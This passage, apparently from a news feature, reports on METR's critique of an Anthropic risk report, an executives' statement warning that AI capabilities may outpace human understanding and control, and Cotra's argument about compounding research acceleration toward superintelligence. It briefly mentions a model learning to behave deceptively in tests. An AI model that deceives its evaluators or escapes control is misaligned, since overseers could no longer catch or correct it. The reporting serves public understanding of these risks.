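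METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking the danger of a large acceleration before AI can do all of the research. People would still be in charge at that stage, but they would have less time to notice a model that had learned to behave deceptively in tests, or to prepare for one that could help somebody make a weapon.

AI developers have voiced the same fear. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes an AI newsletter, reprinted a joint statement signed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others. The signatories warn of a real risk that capabilities will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say that governments and companies may need the option to buy time, but that competition makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone.

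Cotra worries that the acceleration will compound. If a twofold acceleration produces better AI researchers, and they produce a larger acceleration, a simple extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. She calls this extrapolation naive. It holds only if each round of gains outweighs the growing difficulty of the next, a condition that the growth model left open and that one year of data at one company can't establish.

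AI could also speed up safety work, and precautions might then keep pace. That depends on whether agents are as useful for safety research as for improving benchmark scores, and on how much compute companies give to each. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR reached any conclusion.
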